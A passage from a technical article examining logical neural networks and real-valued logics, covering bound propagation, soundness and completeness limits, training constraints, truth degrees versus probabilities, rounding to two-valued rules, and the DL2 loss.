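| Round 1, wetness rule | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Round 2, rain rule | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Round 3 | no change | no change | no change |

Working backwards through both rules from the sensor reading lowers the upper bound on rain from 1 to 0.9. An ordinary network computes only from inputs to outputs, so it would need separate training to do this.

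If the sensor had limited "slippery" to 0.5, the wetness rule would have made "wet" at most 0.55, while the rain rule made it at least 0.7. The lower bound would have exceeded the upper bound, so the four premises could not all hold.

### Why the bounds settle, and when they are safe

Lower bounds only rise and can't exceed 1, and upper bounds only fall and can't go below 0, so each bound approaches a limit. This is the core of the convergence theorem in *Logical Neural Networks*: if the connectives are monotonic and there are no quantifiers, the passes bring the bounds within any tolerance ε of their limits in finite time.

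The theorem doesn't limit the number of rounds, which can be large. Suppose training has set the weight of q and the bias in "if q then p" to 1.01. This rule is fully true only if q is at most p/1.01. If the ordinary rule "if p then q" is also fully true and p is at most 0.8, both p and q must be 0. But each round divides the upper bounds by only 1.01, so they take about 670 rounds to fall below 0.001 and never reach 0.

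With quantifiers, the passes may also keep creating bounds for new objects. The bounds for each object would still converge, but the network as a whole might never finish.

Inference in a logical neural network is sound because each step removes only degrees that are impossible given the current bounds. Any assignment that satisfies all the premises has degrees within the initial bounds, so its degrees stay within the bounds after every step. The final bounds on a conclusion therefore contain every degree that the premises allow it to have. This is true whatever the order of the steps, and even if the passes are stopped early. The IBM team gives a formal proof only for a variant whose bounds limit probabilities, but the reasoning is the same.

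Even a small error in one step can break the argument. According to the appendix of *Logical Neural Networks*, a "for all" neuron takes both bounds from the instance with the lowest upper bound. If "Ann smokes" is exactly 0.8 and "Bob smokes" is unknown, this would give "everyone smokes" the degree 0.8, although Bob's degree could be 0. The sound method takes the minimum of the lower bounds and the minimum of the upper bounds separately, which gives 0 to 0.8.

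### What the passes miss

In the road example, the final bounds on each atomic statement are as tight as possible, but the bounds on a combination of statements may not be. For "it rained and the road is not slippery", an upward pass combines the highest degree for rain, 0.9, with the highest degree for "not slippery", 0.35, and concludes that the whole statement is at most 0.25. The two rules together require "slippery" to be at most 0.15 below "it rained", so the true maximum is 0.15. The upward pass gives a looser bound because it uses the separate bounds on rain and slipperiness without the relation between them.

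In other cases the passes find nothing. Suppose "p or q" and "p or not q", both using the strong "or", are fully true, and nothing else is known about p and q. In two-valued logic p must be true, because the first premise requires it if q is false and the second requires it if q is true. In Łukasiewicz logic, the premises mean that p + q is at least 1 and that p is at least q, which together entail that p is at least 0.5.

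With ordinary weights, the downward formula for the lower bound of p in "p or q" is

lower bound of "p or q" − upper bound of q.

In "p or q", the lower bound of p is the lower bound of the whole formula minus the upper bound of q, which is 1 − 1 = 0. In "p or not q", the upper bound of "not q" is also 1, so the lower bound of p is again 0. The same calculation gives 0 as the lower bound of q and of "not q". The upper bounds stay at 1 because a fully true "or" sets no upper limit on its parts. The network stops after one round with the bounds of p still at 0 and 1.

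The square of possible assignments to p and q shows why. The premise "p or q" cuts off one triangle and "p or not q" cuts off another, leaving only points where p ≥ 0.5. But bounds on p and q can only describe a rectangle, and after either premise alone, the smallest rectangle containing the remaining points is still the whole square. The network therefore loses the information in each premise before it can combine them. MD-sentences avoid this by keeping track of pairs of values.

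The same weakness affects single formulas. In Łukasiewicz logic, "if p then p" is fully true for every p. If p is unknown, the upward pass computes the formula's lower bound from the highest possible truth value of the if-part and the lowest possible truth value of the then-part, as if they were different statements. The result is 0, so the network can't derive that the formula is true.

One can recover some missing conclusions by assuming their opposite. If we add the assumption that p is at most 0.49, "p or q" makes q at least 0.51 and "p or not q" makes q at most 0.49. The bounds cross, so p must be above 0.49. But this method also fails if the network can't detect the contradiction. Consider three fully true premises about a lamp:

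- It is red or green.
- It is not red or not green.
- It is either both red and green, or neither.

The first two premises require the truth degrees of "red" and "green" to add up to 1, which gives the third premise a degree of 0. The premises therefore contradict each other in both two-valued and Łukasiewicz logic, so they entail every statement. But no local step tightens any bound, so the network reports no contradiction.

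Splitting the problem into cases would help with both examples. If q is at most 0.5, "p or q" makes p at least 0.5. If q is at least 0.5, "p or not q" does the same. A similar split on "red" exposes the contradiction about the lamp. But problems with many unknown statements may need many splits, and each one can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially, as it does with exact methods. Because entailment in Łukasiewicz logic is co-NP-complete, a network that always finishes in a few rounds will probably miss some valid conclusions.

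### What the completeness claim covers

In the 2022 version of their paper, Fagin and colleagues write that their results "provide provably sound and complete logical inference for LNNs" (logical neural networks). The claim concerns the weighted logic that the networks use, for which the MD-sentence proof system is complete. The networks run upward and downward passes instead of that proof system, and the examples above show that the claim cannot be true of those passes.

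Riegel, who helped write both papers, first presents the complete proof system and the decision procedure, then calls for a separate method that needs less computation and can run on standard neural network software. That method is the passes, which Riegel describes as sound but not complete because "dependencies between truth values are not tracked". An extension of the network could model these dependencies, Riegel adds.

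An engineer who needs complete answers can give a trained network's weights to an exact solver. Fagin and colleagues explain that their decision procedure still works if the weights are fixed rational numbers and the weighted functions are piecewise linear. The completeness theorem still covers networks with smooth activation functions, such as the logistic function, but linear programming can no longer decide what follows. The first-order theorem of Badia and colleagues also covers only the logic, not the network's passes.

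### Training without losing the logic

Training can adjust the weights, the biases, and the bounds on facts and rules. The loss combines an ordinary measure of error with a contradiction loss, which adds up how far each neuron's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the lower bound on "wet" is 0.7 and the upper bound is 0.55, that neuron adds 0.15 to the contradiction loss. This loss needs no labelled examples because the contradictions come from the rules and facts.

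Without further limits, training could turn an "and" neuron into something else. The IBM team prevents this with linear constraints on the weights and bias. For an "and" with inputs 1 to n, all weights must be at least 0, and two conditions must hold:

- If every input is at α, the output is at least α: β − (w₁ + … + wₙ)(1−α) ≥ α.
- If input i is at 1−α and the others are at 1, the output is at most 1−α: β − wᵢα ≤ 1−α, for every i.

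These conditions guarantee that true inputs give a true output and that one false input makes the output false. The earlier "and" with weights of 0.3 fails the second condition. Ordinary Łukasiewicz "and" fails the first if α is below 1. With α = 0.9, two inputs of 0.9 count as true, but their conjunction is 0.8, which is below α. Weights of 2 and a bias of 1.6 satisfy both conditions. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.9 then give 1, and inputs of 1 and 0.1 give 0.

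This repair changes the meaning of intermediate degrees. With the same weights and bias, inputs of 0.7 and 1 give 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. A statement that is neither true nor false therefore becomes fully true when joined to a true statement with "and", which no t-norm allows. The constraints also require the threshold α to be above n/(n+1) for an "and" with n inputs, so ten inputs need a threshold above 0.909.

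The constraints also prevent any weight from reaching 0, so training can't discard a useless input. A logical neural network therefore has a slack variable for each weight, which lets training violate the corresponding constraint in exchange for a penalty. Riegel describes an ordinary neural network as the special case in which the slacks are large. The slacks add flexibility, but a trained network with non-zero slacks may no longer compute the connectives in its formulas, so someone has to inspect the slacks before relying on the logic.

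As an alternative, the team proposes a "tailored" activation function, which changes shape as the weights change. For "and", it joins four points with straight lines. With two inputs of weight 1 and α = 0.9, it maps weighted sums of 0, 1.1, 1.8 and 2 to outputs of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, respectively. Two inputs of 0.9 add up to 1.8, so the output is 0.9, which is true. Inputs of 1 and 0.1 add up to 1.1, so the output is 0.1, which is false. The function needs no constraints, and a weight can fall to 0.

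The main text of *Logical Neural Networks* presents this function as a guarantee that true and false inputs always give the right output. The appendix qualifies this for unequal weights, because the guarantee then holds only for the input with the largest weight. If the weights are 1 and 0.5, the conjunction of a fully true first input and a fully false second input is about 0.53, which is neither true nor false. The team considers this desirable because an input with a low weight should have little influence, but it departs from classical logic, in which the conjunction would be false.

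Tailored functions also cause problems in downward passes. With the function above, "and" is exactly 0 only if both inputs are 0. If "p and q" is 0 and p is 1, an exact inverse forces both p and q to 0, which contradicts p's value of 1. In two-valued logic, the right conclusion is that q is false. To avoid the contradiction, the team compares the exact inverse with a second calculation based on two-valued logic and keeps the looser bound. In tests, this method could still tighten a bound slightly without evidence, within the ranges that count as true or false. The team ignores such changes because they don't affect the label, but a user who relies on the numerical bounds loses the soundness guarantee.

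Removing contradictions can also alter the data. The team trained a network on the first group of eight people from the smoking example that Serafini and d'Avila Garcez had used for logic tensor networks. With the five original rules and three more that another program had learned from the data, the network began with 121 contradictions. Training removed them all by loosening the rules and changing the facts. In a run with only the original rules, the lower bound on "smoking causes cancer" fell to 0.57. For f and g, the two smokers without cancer, the trained network put "smokes" between 0.58 and 0.82 and "has cancer" between 0.16 and 0.42. These bounds are consistent with the loosened rules but exclude the recorded values.

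A contradiction loss of 0 doesn't prove that the premises are consistent either. The three premises about the lamp have a loss of 0 from the start, so minimizing it would not change them.

### The experiments of 2020

The IBM team tested soundness and completeness on the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), an artificial database about a university. The database contained 102,707 facts, each linking two items by a relation. The team turned its rules into a network of 257 nodes, whose bounds stopped changing after three rounds according to the main text, or four according to the appendix. The network then answered all 14 benchmark queries with full precision and recall, giving no wrong answers and missing no right ones.

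Stardog, a conventional database with a reasoning engine, also got everything right. Two others, Virtuoso and Blazegraph, gave no wrong answers but had average recalls of 72% and 78%. On one query, each returned 5,916 of the 7,790 correct answers.

The team also added a false rule that a "degree from" relation links someone to a person instead of a university. Another rule prevented anything from being both a person and a university. The bounds crossed at the false rule, the network reduced that rule's weight, and all 14 answers were again correct. Conventional reasoners typically stop then and require a correction. Handling the error automatically is useful, though the test covered only one simple error.

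The team tested the network's theorem proving on problems from TPTP, a library of more than 22,000. It chose 937 problems about common-sense reasoning and removed those with functions or the equals sign, which the network couldn't handle. Only 25 problems remained, all listed in the appendix at the lowest difficulty level. The network proved them all within seconds.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of completeness, because no number of successes can rule out a missed conclusion on another problem. Proving the 25 theorems is even weaker evidence of soundness, since a program that called every statement a theorem would also have got them all right. The LUBM results are more informative about soundness because a wrong answer would have lowered the precision.

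When testing a network, the kind of problem matters more than the number of problems. If every rule has the form "if A and B, then C", all the rules and some facts are fully true, and nothing else is known, the passes find every atomic statement that must be fully true. This is because assigning degree 1 to each statement they derive and 0 to all the others satisfies every rule, so no other atomic statement has to be fully true. Testing on a database with millions of such facts would therefore never reveal the gap, but testing on "p or q" and "p or not q" would. *Logical Neural Networks* does not report whether any of the queries or theorems required reasoning by cases. IBM has published the code, so engineers can try problems from their own field that require it before they trust a network's failure to find a conclusion.

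## Can a degree of truth be read as a probability?

A network that recognises cats usually learns to output probabilities. The standard training loss is lowest when outputs match frequencies, so about 83% of the photographs that score 0.83 should show a cat. Engineers often feed this 0.83 into the connectives of a real-valued logic, which treat it as a truth degree. Probabilities and truth degrees both lie between 0 and 1, so the program runs without an error, but the result is generally not the probability of the compound statement.

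According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* entry, many-valued logics are truth-functional, like two-valued logic, which means that the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. Degrees of truth therefore differ from probabilities, which aren't truth-functional.

### Equal inputs, different answers

Suppose A is the statement that a fair coin lands heads, so A has probability 0.5. The probability of "A and B" depends on what B is, even if B also has probability 0.5.

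| B | Probability of "A and B" |
|---|---|
| The same coin lands tails | 0 |
| A second coin lands heads | 0.25 |
| The same coin lands heads | 0.5 |

Other choices of B give every value in between. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic always gives 0, product logic 0.25 and Gödel logic 0.5, so each is right in only one of the three rows.

The next table combines A with itself and with its negation, using 1−x for "not" and the strong "and" and "or".

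| Formula | Correct probability | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A and A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A or A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A or not A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Łukasiewicz logic gives the correct probability when a statement is combined with its negation, but not when it is combined with itself. Gödel logic does the reverse, and product logic is wrong in both cases. Choosing a different function would not help, because when A is 0.5, "A and A" and "A and not A" both combine 0.5 with 0.5. Any function therefore gives them the same value, but their probabilities are 0.5 and 0. Defining "not A" as "if A then 0" would not help either, because Gödel and product logic would then give "not A" a value of 0 instead of 0.5.

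A logic can use probabilities as its truth values if it gives up truth-functionality. Nils Nilsson's *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) does this. When every probability is 0 or 1, entailment in Nilsson's logic is the same as in two-valued logic.

### The Fréchet bounds

The probabilities of A and B, written a and b, limit the probability of "A and B" but don't determine it.

1. Whenever "A and B" is true, A is true and so is B. The probability of "A and B" is therefore at most a and at most b.
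2. Adding a and b counts the cases where both are true twice, so the probability of "A or B" is a + b minus the probability of "A and B".
3. The probability of "A or B" can't exceed 1, so the probability of "A and B" is at least a+b−1. It is also at least 0.

Together these steps give

max(0, a+b−1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For "A and B", the lower bound is the Łukasiewicz "and", and the upper bound is the Gödel "and". For "A or B", the lower bound is the Gödel "or", max(a, b), and the upper bound is the Łukasiewicz "or", min(1, a+b).

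These bounds are the tightest possible without more information about A and B. All the possible cases can be represented as a line of length 1, with A covering a stretch of length a at the left end and B covering a stretch of length b. If B also starts at the left end, the overlap is min(a, b). As B slides to the right end, the overlap shrinks continuously to max(0, a+b−1), so it takes every value between the two bounds. The product ab is one of these values, and it is correct when A and B are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other.

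Some Łukasiewicz inferences therefore carry over to probabilities. If A has a probability of at least 0.8 and "not A or B" a probability of at least 0.9, then B has a probability of at least 0.7, the same minimum that graded modus ponens gives in Łukasiewicz logic. The minimums from product logic (0.72) and Gödel logic (0.8) can be too high for probabilities. For example, A and B could both be true with probability 0.7, only A with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.2. Both premises then hold, but B has a probability of only 0.7.

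In this calculation, the rule means "not A or B". Many people who attach 0.9 to a rule instead mean that B is true in 90% of the cases where A is true. "A and B" then has a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and so does B. Under this reading the minimum from product logic is correct, so an engineer has to know what the number on a rule means before choosing how to reason with it.

### Probability bounds in a logical neural network

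*Logical Neural Networks* describes a variant of the network whose bounds limit probabilities instead of truth degrees. The upward and downward passes are unchanged, but each bound has its own function. For "A and B", the lower bound is the Łukasiewicz "and" of the two lower bounds, and the upper bound is the minimum of the two upper bounds. If A and B both have probability 0.5, an ordinary Łukasiewicz network gives "A and B" the value 0, while the variant gives the range 0 to 0.5.

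The downward passes use similar reasoning. Whenever A is true, either "A and B" is true or B is false. If "A and B" has probability at most 0.2 and B has probability at least 0.9, then A has probability at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The IBM team proved that these bounds are sound. If at least one probability distribution over the two-valued assignments fits the initial bounds, the network's lower bound on any formula is never above the lowest probability that the initial bounds allow, and its upper bound is never below the highest. To prove this, the team showed that none of the eighteen update formulas excludes a distribution that fits the current bounds. Therefore, if a lower bound ever rises above its upper bound, no distribution fits the initial bounds.

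The theorem allows the bounds to be loose. If A has probability 0.5, the network places "A and not A" between 0 and 0.5, although the correct probability is 0. In the earlier example, it leaves p between 0 and 1 even if "p or q" and "p or not q" are both certain, which makes p certain too. The theorem also doesn't cover trained importance weights, because the variant's formulas don't contain any.

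Linear programming can find the tightest bounds, using one unknown for the probability of each two-valued assignment. For p and q there are four assignments, and the two premises give probability 0 to both assignments in which p is false, so p has probability 1. With n atomic statements there are 2ⁿ unknowns, so a method that needs less computation is attractive even though its bounds are looser.

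### A proof system for probabilities

The enforce rule for MD-sentences in the 2022 version of Fagin and colleagues' paper also relies on truth-functionality, because it tests each tuple of degrees against the connectives' functions. The 2024 version extends the system to truth values that are probabilities.

Replacing each function with its Fréchet bounds would not be enough, because this checks each connective separately. For example, the formulas A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" could have the values 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The value 0 is within the bounds for "and", and 0.5 is within the bounds for "or". But if "A and B" has probability 0, "A or B" must have probability 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1, so no probability distribution produces these four values.

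A correct test considers all the formulas together and keeps a tuple exactly when some distribution over the two-valued assignments gives every formula its listed probability. With this test in the enforce rule, the earlier completeness argument still works, because every remaining tuple comes from a distribution that satisfies the premises, where before it came from a single assignment. However, the test may have to consider all 2ⁿ assignments.

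*On probability and logic* (2016) shows that this approach loses nothing in two-valued logic, since assigning probabilities to formulas is equivalent to assigning them to truth assignments. *Probabilities are always axiomatizable* (2025) proves that for a wide range of propositional logics, including non-classical ones, an algorithm can find axioms that describe the logic's probability functions. Finitely many axioms are enough if the logic has finitely many variables, but at least one logic with infinitely many variables needs infinitely many axioms.

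### Counting assignments

If a system has a single distribution instead of bounds, it can compute the exact probability of a formula by adding up the probabilities of the two-valued assignments that make it true. This is called weighted model counting because logicians call a satisfying assignment a model.

De Smet and De Raedt illustrate it with their rule that happiness requires a coffee or a publication. If a network gives "happy" probability 0.8, "coffee" 0.5 and "publication" 0.4, and the three are independent, the probability of each assignment is a product of three numbers.

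| Happy | Coffee | Publication | Probability | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |
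| no | no | no | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |

The seven assignments that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 0.76. Łukasiewicz logic would give the rule a degree of truth of 1, whereas the product connectives of logic tensor networks give it 0.76. These connectives give the exact probability whenever the atomic statements are independent and each occurs only once in the formula.

The product connectives stop being exact when a statement repeats within a formula. For example, "(A and B) or (A and not B)" is a longer way to write A. If A and B are independent and both have probability 0.5, the product connectives give the longer version 0.44, while counting gives 0.5. Counting always gives equivalent formulas the same value, because it depends only on which assignments make a formula true.

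Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses this count for training. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.76, or about 0.27. If the network raised the probability of "publication" from 0.4 to 0.6, the rule's probability would rise to 0.84 and the loss would fall to about 0.17.

DeepProbLog also uses the count to compute predictions. To find the probability that two handwritten digits add up to 4, it takes the five pairs 0+4, 1+3, 2+2, 3+1 and 4+0, multiplies the network's probabilities for the two digits in each pair, and adds the five products. The network can therefore be trained on the correct sums, without labels for the individual digits. Derkinderen and colleagues point out that writing out the rule for every combination of digits and sums would give 1,900 instances, while a search for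 proofs that the sum is 4 needs only five.

Such savings matter because the number of assignments doubles with each atomic statement, reaching about a million for twenty statements and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Even deciding whether a formula's probability is above 0 is NP-complete, because when every atomic statement has probability 0.5, this is the same as deciding whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

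Many practical formulas have a structure that makes counting much faster. If an alarm sounds for a burglary or an earthquake, which occur independently with probabilities b and e, it sounds with probability b + (1−b)e. Computing this takes one multiplication instead of a sum over assignments. Derkinderen and colleagues' software compiles formulas into circuits of such operations. Computing the probability and its gradient then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but for some formulas the circuit is exponentially large.

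### The assumption of independent outputs

Counting gives exact probabilities only for the distribution it is given. De Smet and De Raedt note that DeepProbLog and NeurASP, a similar system, calculate the probability of an assignment by multiplying the networks' outputs for its atomic statements, as in the table above. This assumes that the statements are independent of one another given the networks' inputs.

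The assumption is reasonable for two digits in separate images, since a smudge on one is not evidence about the other. It is more doubtful in medicine. *Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer’s Disease A/T/N Framework* describes a system whose networks estimate whether a participant tests positive for amyloid (A), tau (T) and neurodegeneration (N). One rule gives a participant with all three a 0.95 probability of Alzheimer's disease. Suppose the networks give each finding 0.8 and no other rule applies.

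| How the three findings are related | Probability of all three | Probability of Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap as little as possible | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| They are independent | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| They always occur together | 0.8 | 0.76 |

The networks' outputs are the same in every row. If the findings tend to occur together, as signs of one disease often do, a system that assumes independence will underestimate the risk.

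Assuming independence can also distort training. Suppose a traffic light is always either red or green, never both, and a blurred photograph doesn't show which. A network should then give each colour a probability of 0.5, and give a probability of 1 to exactly one colour showing. With independent outputs r and g, the probability of exactly one colour is r(1−g) + (1−r)g, which is 0.5 when both outputs are 0.5. This expression is a weighted average of 1−g and g, with weights r and 1−r. Unless r is 0 or 1, it can equal 1 only if 1−g and g are both 1, which is impossible. Semantic loss therefore pushes the network towards one colour, even though the photograph doesn't favour either.

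Engineers can avoid this by using one output for "red" and defining "green" as "not red". More generally, a network can output a probability for every combination of truth values, but n statements then require 2ⁿ−1 numbers. Semantic probabilistic layers use a more compact representation that can still capture dependence between statements.

### Vagueness, uncertainty and speed

Derkinderen and colleagues argue that fuzzy logic was designed for vagueness, while machine learning mostly deals with uncertainty. If a man is 1.78 metres tall, "he is tall" may be true to degree 0.6, and measuring him again won't make it simply true or false. But a photograph that a classifier scores 0.83 for "cat" either shows a cat or doesn't, and a better photograph could show which. Vagueness and uncertainty can also occur together. If the man's height is unknown, the degree to which he is tall is itself uncertain,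 and a system can put a probability distribution over truth degrees, as NeuPSL does.

Some philosophers doubt that degrees of truth are suitable even for vagueness. In 1975 Kit Fine considered a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red. "It is pink and it is red" seems plainly false, since the two colours exclude each other, but "it is pink and it is pink" seems no less true than "it is pink". If "pink" and "red" both have degree 0.5, no truth function for "and" can give both results. A defender of fuzzy logic can reply that the blob is somewhat pink and somewhat red, so the first statement is partly true. The same reply fails for a coin toss, because a coin can't land partly heads and partly tails.

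Truth degrees have the practical advantage of being fast to compute. Evaluating a formula with real-valued connectives takes one pass, and the work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. The result need not be a correct probability if it only guides training and the trained network is then tested separately. But it is a mistake to base a decision on the result as if it were a correct probability.

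Suppose a network gives each of a building's fifty rooms an independent 0.02 probability of being on fire. The probability of a fire somewhere in the building is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. The Gödel "or" gives 0.02, which would make the danger look negligible, and the Łukasiewicz "or" gives 1, which would make a fire look certain. The product "or" gives the correct 0.64. But if the fifty outputs came from cameras in the same room, all reporting the same possible fire, the correct answer would be 0.02, and the product "or" would still give 0.64.

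## When does a high degree of truth mean that the two-valued rule holds?

Most people who put a rule into a neuro-symbolic system want the ordinary, two-valued rule to hold. A hospital whose rule is "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, don't prescribe it" has little use for a system that satisfies the rule to degree 0.9. Engineers use the real-valued formula as a stand-in because they can train a network on it.

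A stand-in is sound if the ordinary rule holds whenever the formula is fully true. When atomic statements have degrees such as 0.7, we must first convert them to true or false, usually by rounding. Degrees above 0.5 become true, degrees below 0.5 become false, and a degree of exactly 0.5 can become either. The stand-in is then sound if every assignment that makes the formula fully true also makes the ordinary rule true after rounding. Łukasiewicz logic fails this test even though it has a sound and complete proof system.

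### Four clauses that cannot all hold

Consider four clauses about two statements, p and q:

- p or q
- p or not q
- not p or q
- not p or not q

Each clause excludes one of the four two-valued assignments, so together they contradict each other.

But if p and q are both 0.5, the strong "or" of Łukasiewicz logic gives every clause the degree 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so all four are fully true. No other assignment achieves this, because the first and last clauses force p and q to add up to 1 and the middle two force them to be equal.

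A trained network will rarely output exactly 0.5, so this problem rarely affects clauses with two parts. If two degrees add up to at least 1 and neither is 0.5, one of them must be above 0.5, and the clause is still true after rounding. Longer clauses fail much more easily. "p or q or r" is fully true when each statement has degree 0.4, but all three round to false. If a rule requires at least one of ten valves to be open, a network can satisfy it fully by giving "open" a degree of 0.1 for each valve.

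The failure disappears if the degrees stay close enough to 0 and 1. Suppose a clause has k parts, and every atomic statement has a degree below 1/k or above 1−1/k. If the clause is fully true, at least one part has a degree of 1/k or more. That part's degree must then be above 1−1/k, so the part rounds to true. This is why the limits that Fagin and colleagues imposed in their clause tests worked.

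### Why rounding works with minimum and maximum

Suppose "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum, "not" is 1−x, and "if A then B" means "not A or B". Then any formula with a degree above 0.5 is true after rounding, and any formula with a degree below 0.5 is false. The proof is by induction on how the formula is built from its parts.

1. For atomic statements, this is how rounding works.
2. "Not A" is above 0.5 exactly when A is below 0.5, and the other way round.
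3. If "A and B" is above 0.5, so are A and B, and both round to true. If it is below 0.5, so is A or B, and that one rounds to false.
4. If "A or B" is above 0.5, so is A or B, and that one rounds to true. If it is below 0.5, both are, and both round to false.

A degree of 0.51 is therefore enough, and the four contradictory clauses can never all exceed 0.5.

The proof depends on all the connectives. If A is 0.2 and B is 0.1, Gödel logic's residuum gives "if A then B" the degree 0.1, although A and B both round to false, which makes the ordinary implication true. The negation of this implication then has degree 0.9, but it is false when A and B are rounded first. If "not" is also Gödel logic's own, which gives 0 for any degree above 0, rounding works if every degree above 0 counts as true. This kind of rounding also preserves full truth in product logic, but few users would want an output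 of 0.01 to count as true.

Product connectives with 1−x for "not" fall in between. The product xy, used for "and", is 1 only if both x and y are 1, and x+y−xy, used for "or", is 1 only if at least one of them is. A formula with degree 1 therefore stays true when the values of its atoms are rounded to 0 or 1, but a formula with a degree just below 1 may become false.

| Connectives, with 1−x for "not" | Degree that guarantees the rounded rule | Clause that rounds to false |
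|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | Any degree above 0.5 | None above 0.5 |
| Product | Exactly 1 | Ten statements at 0.4, joined by "or": 0.994 |
| Łukasiewicz | None | Three statements at 0.4, joined by "or": 1 |

The guarantee for product connectives rarely applies in practice, because the usual output functions of neural networks approach 0 and 1 without reaching them.

### How a two-valued law comes back

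Proof by cases infers B from "A implies B" and "not A implies B". Fagin and colleagues recovered this two-valued law by restricting either A or B to 0 or 1. When both values are strictly between 0 and 1, how much of the law still holds depends on the logic.

Under the Łukasiewicz functions, the formula's degree is the largest of A, 1−A, B and 1−B. The degree is 0.5 only if both statements are exactly 0.5, and it is at least 0.9 if either is within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The law therefore gradually comes closer to full truth as a network becomes more confident, but it is fully true only if one statement is exactly 0 or 1.

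In Gödel logic with its own negation, the formula has the same degree as B when A's degree is above 0 and no higher than B's, and is fully true otherwise. Confidence that a statement is false therefore doesn't help unless its degree is exactly 0. Fagin and colleagues note that the formula has at least degree t if the degree of either statement must be 0 or at least t. Using 1−x for "not" and reading "if A then B" as "not A or B" would keep the formula's degree at 0.5 or higher, because a law that holds in every two-valued assignment can't round to false.

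### One rule, several losses

An engineer could write "if there is smoke, the alarm sounds and the doors unlock" as a single rule, split it into one rule for the alarm and one for the doors, or accidentally include the single rule twice. These three versions are equivalent in two-valued logic. The table gives their degrees of truth when "smoke" is 0.8, "alarm" is 0.7 and "doors" is 0.6, using the strong "and" and reading "if A then B" as "not A or B".

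| How the rule is written | Łukasiewicz | Product | Minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate rules | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| One combined rule | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| The combined rule, stated twice | 0 | 0.29 | 0.6 |

If the loss is 1 minus the degree, the Łukasiewicz loss is 0.3, 0.5 or 1, depending only on how the engineer wrote the rule. The two separate rules score higher than the combined one because each score includes 0.2 for the possibility that there is no smoke, while the combined rule's score includes it only once. Repeating a rule lowers the score because the strong "and" counts the rule's shortfall again. Affeldt and colleagues explain that the inventors of one logic for training wanted "A and A" to equal A so that duplicates could not affect the training.

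Minimum and maximum are less sensitive, but they can still give equivalent formulas different degrees. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.5, then "(A and B) or (A and not B)", which is equivalent to A, has degree 0.5. However, two equivalent formulas cannot lie on opposite sides of 0.5, because the same rounded assignment would then make one true and the other false. The other two sets of connectives don't guarantee this, so anyone who reports a rule's degree of satisfaction should also report exactly how they wrote the rule.

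### DL2 and its zero-loss theorem

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) avoids rounding by using comparisons between numbers as atomic statements. For example, "the output for 'cat' is at least 0.9" is already either true or false for a given input and network. DL2 is a differentiable logic, meaning that it translates formulas into functions that can serve as training losses. Its loss measures how badly a comparison fails.

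| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
| s ≤ t | max(s−t, 0) |
| s ≠ t | A fixed positive number ξ if s = t, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | Loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | Loss of A × loss of B |

DL2 treats "s = t" as "s ≤ t and t ≤ s", and "s < t" as "s ≤ t and s ≠ t". Negation has no loss function of its own. DL2 moves each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, and then rewrites the negated comparison, so "not (s ≤ t)" becomes "t < s".

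Fischer and colleagues used a constraint of this kind on a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Several of the classes are kinds of people, such as babies, boys and women, but there is no class for people in general. The constraint adds up the probabilities of all the human classes and requires the total, which is the probability that the photograph shows a person, to be either below ε or above 1−ε. If ε is 0.05 and the total is 0.3, the total is 0.25 too high for the first condition and 0.65 too low for the second, so the loss is 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.16. If the total is 0.02, it meets the first condition and the loss is 0.

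Their theorem states that the loss is 0 exactly when the constraint holds. This is true of comparisons by design. The loss for "and" is a sum, which is 0 exactly when both parts are 0, because no loss is negative. The loss for "or" is a product, which is 0 exactly when at least one factor is 0. The theorem therefore holds for every formula.

DL2 therefore handles the four contradictory clauses correctly. Let p mean that a number u is at least 0.5, and q that a number v is at least 0.5. If u and v are both exactly 0.5, then p and q are true, and the clause "not p or not q" has a loss of ξ². But if u and v are both 0.49, only "p or q" fails, and the total loss is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Moving u and v closer to 0.5 can make the loss as small as one likes, so only a loss of exactly 0 proves that the rules hold. The size of the loss also depends on the units, since "u ≤ 1" and "1,000u ≤ 1,000"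 are the same constraint but the second has a thousand times the loss.

The theorem also applies only to the inputs and network weights used in the calculation. Training minimises the average loss over examples. If a rule covers every input near an example, DL2 uses gradients to search for the nearby input that violates it most, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss there. If the search finds only inputs with zero loss, the rule holds for those inputs, but the search may have missed a violation elsewhere.

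### What machine-checked proofs established

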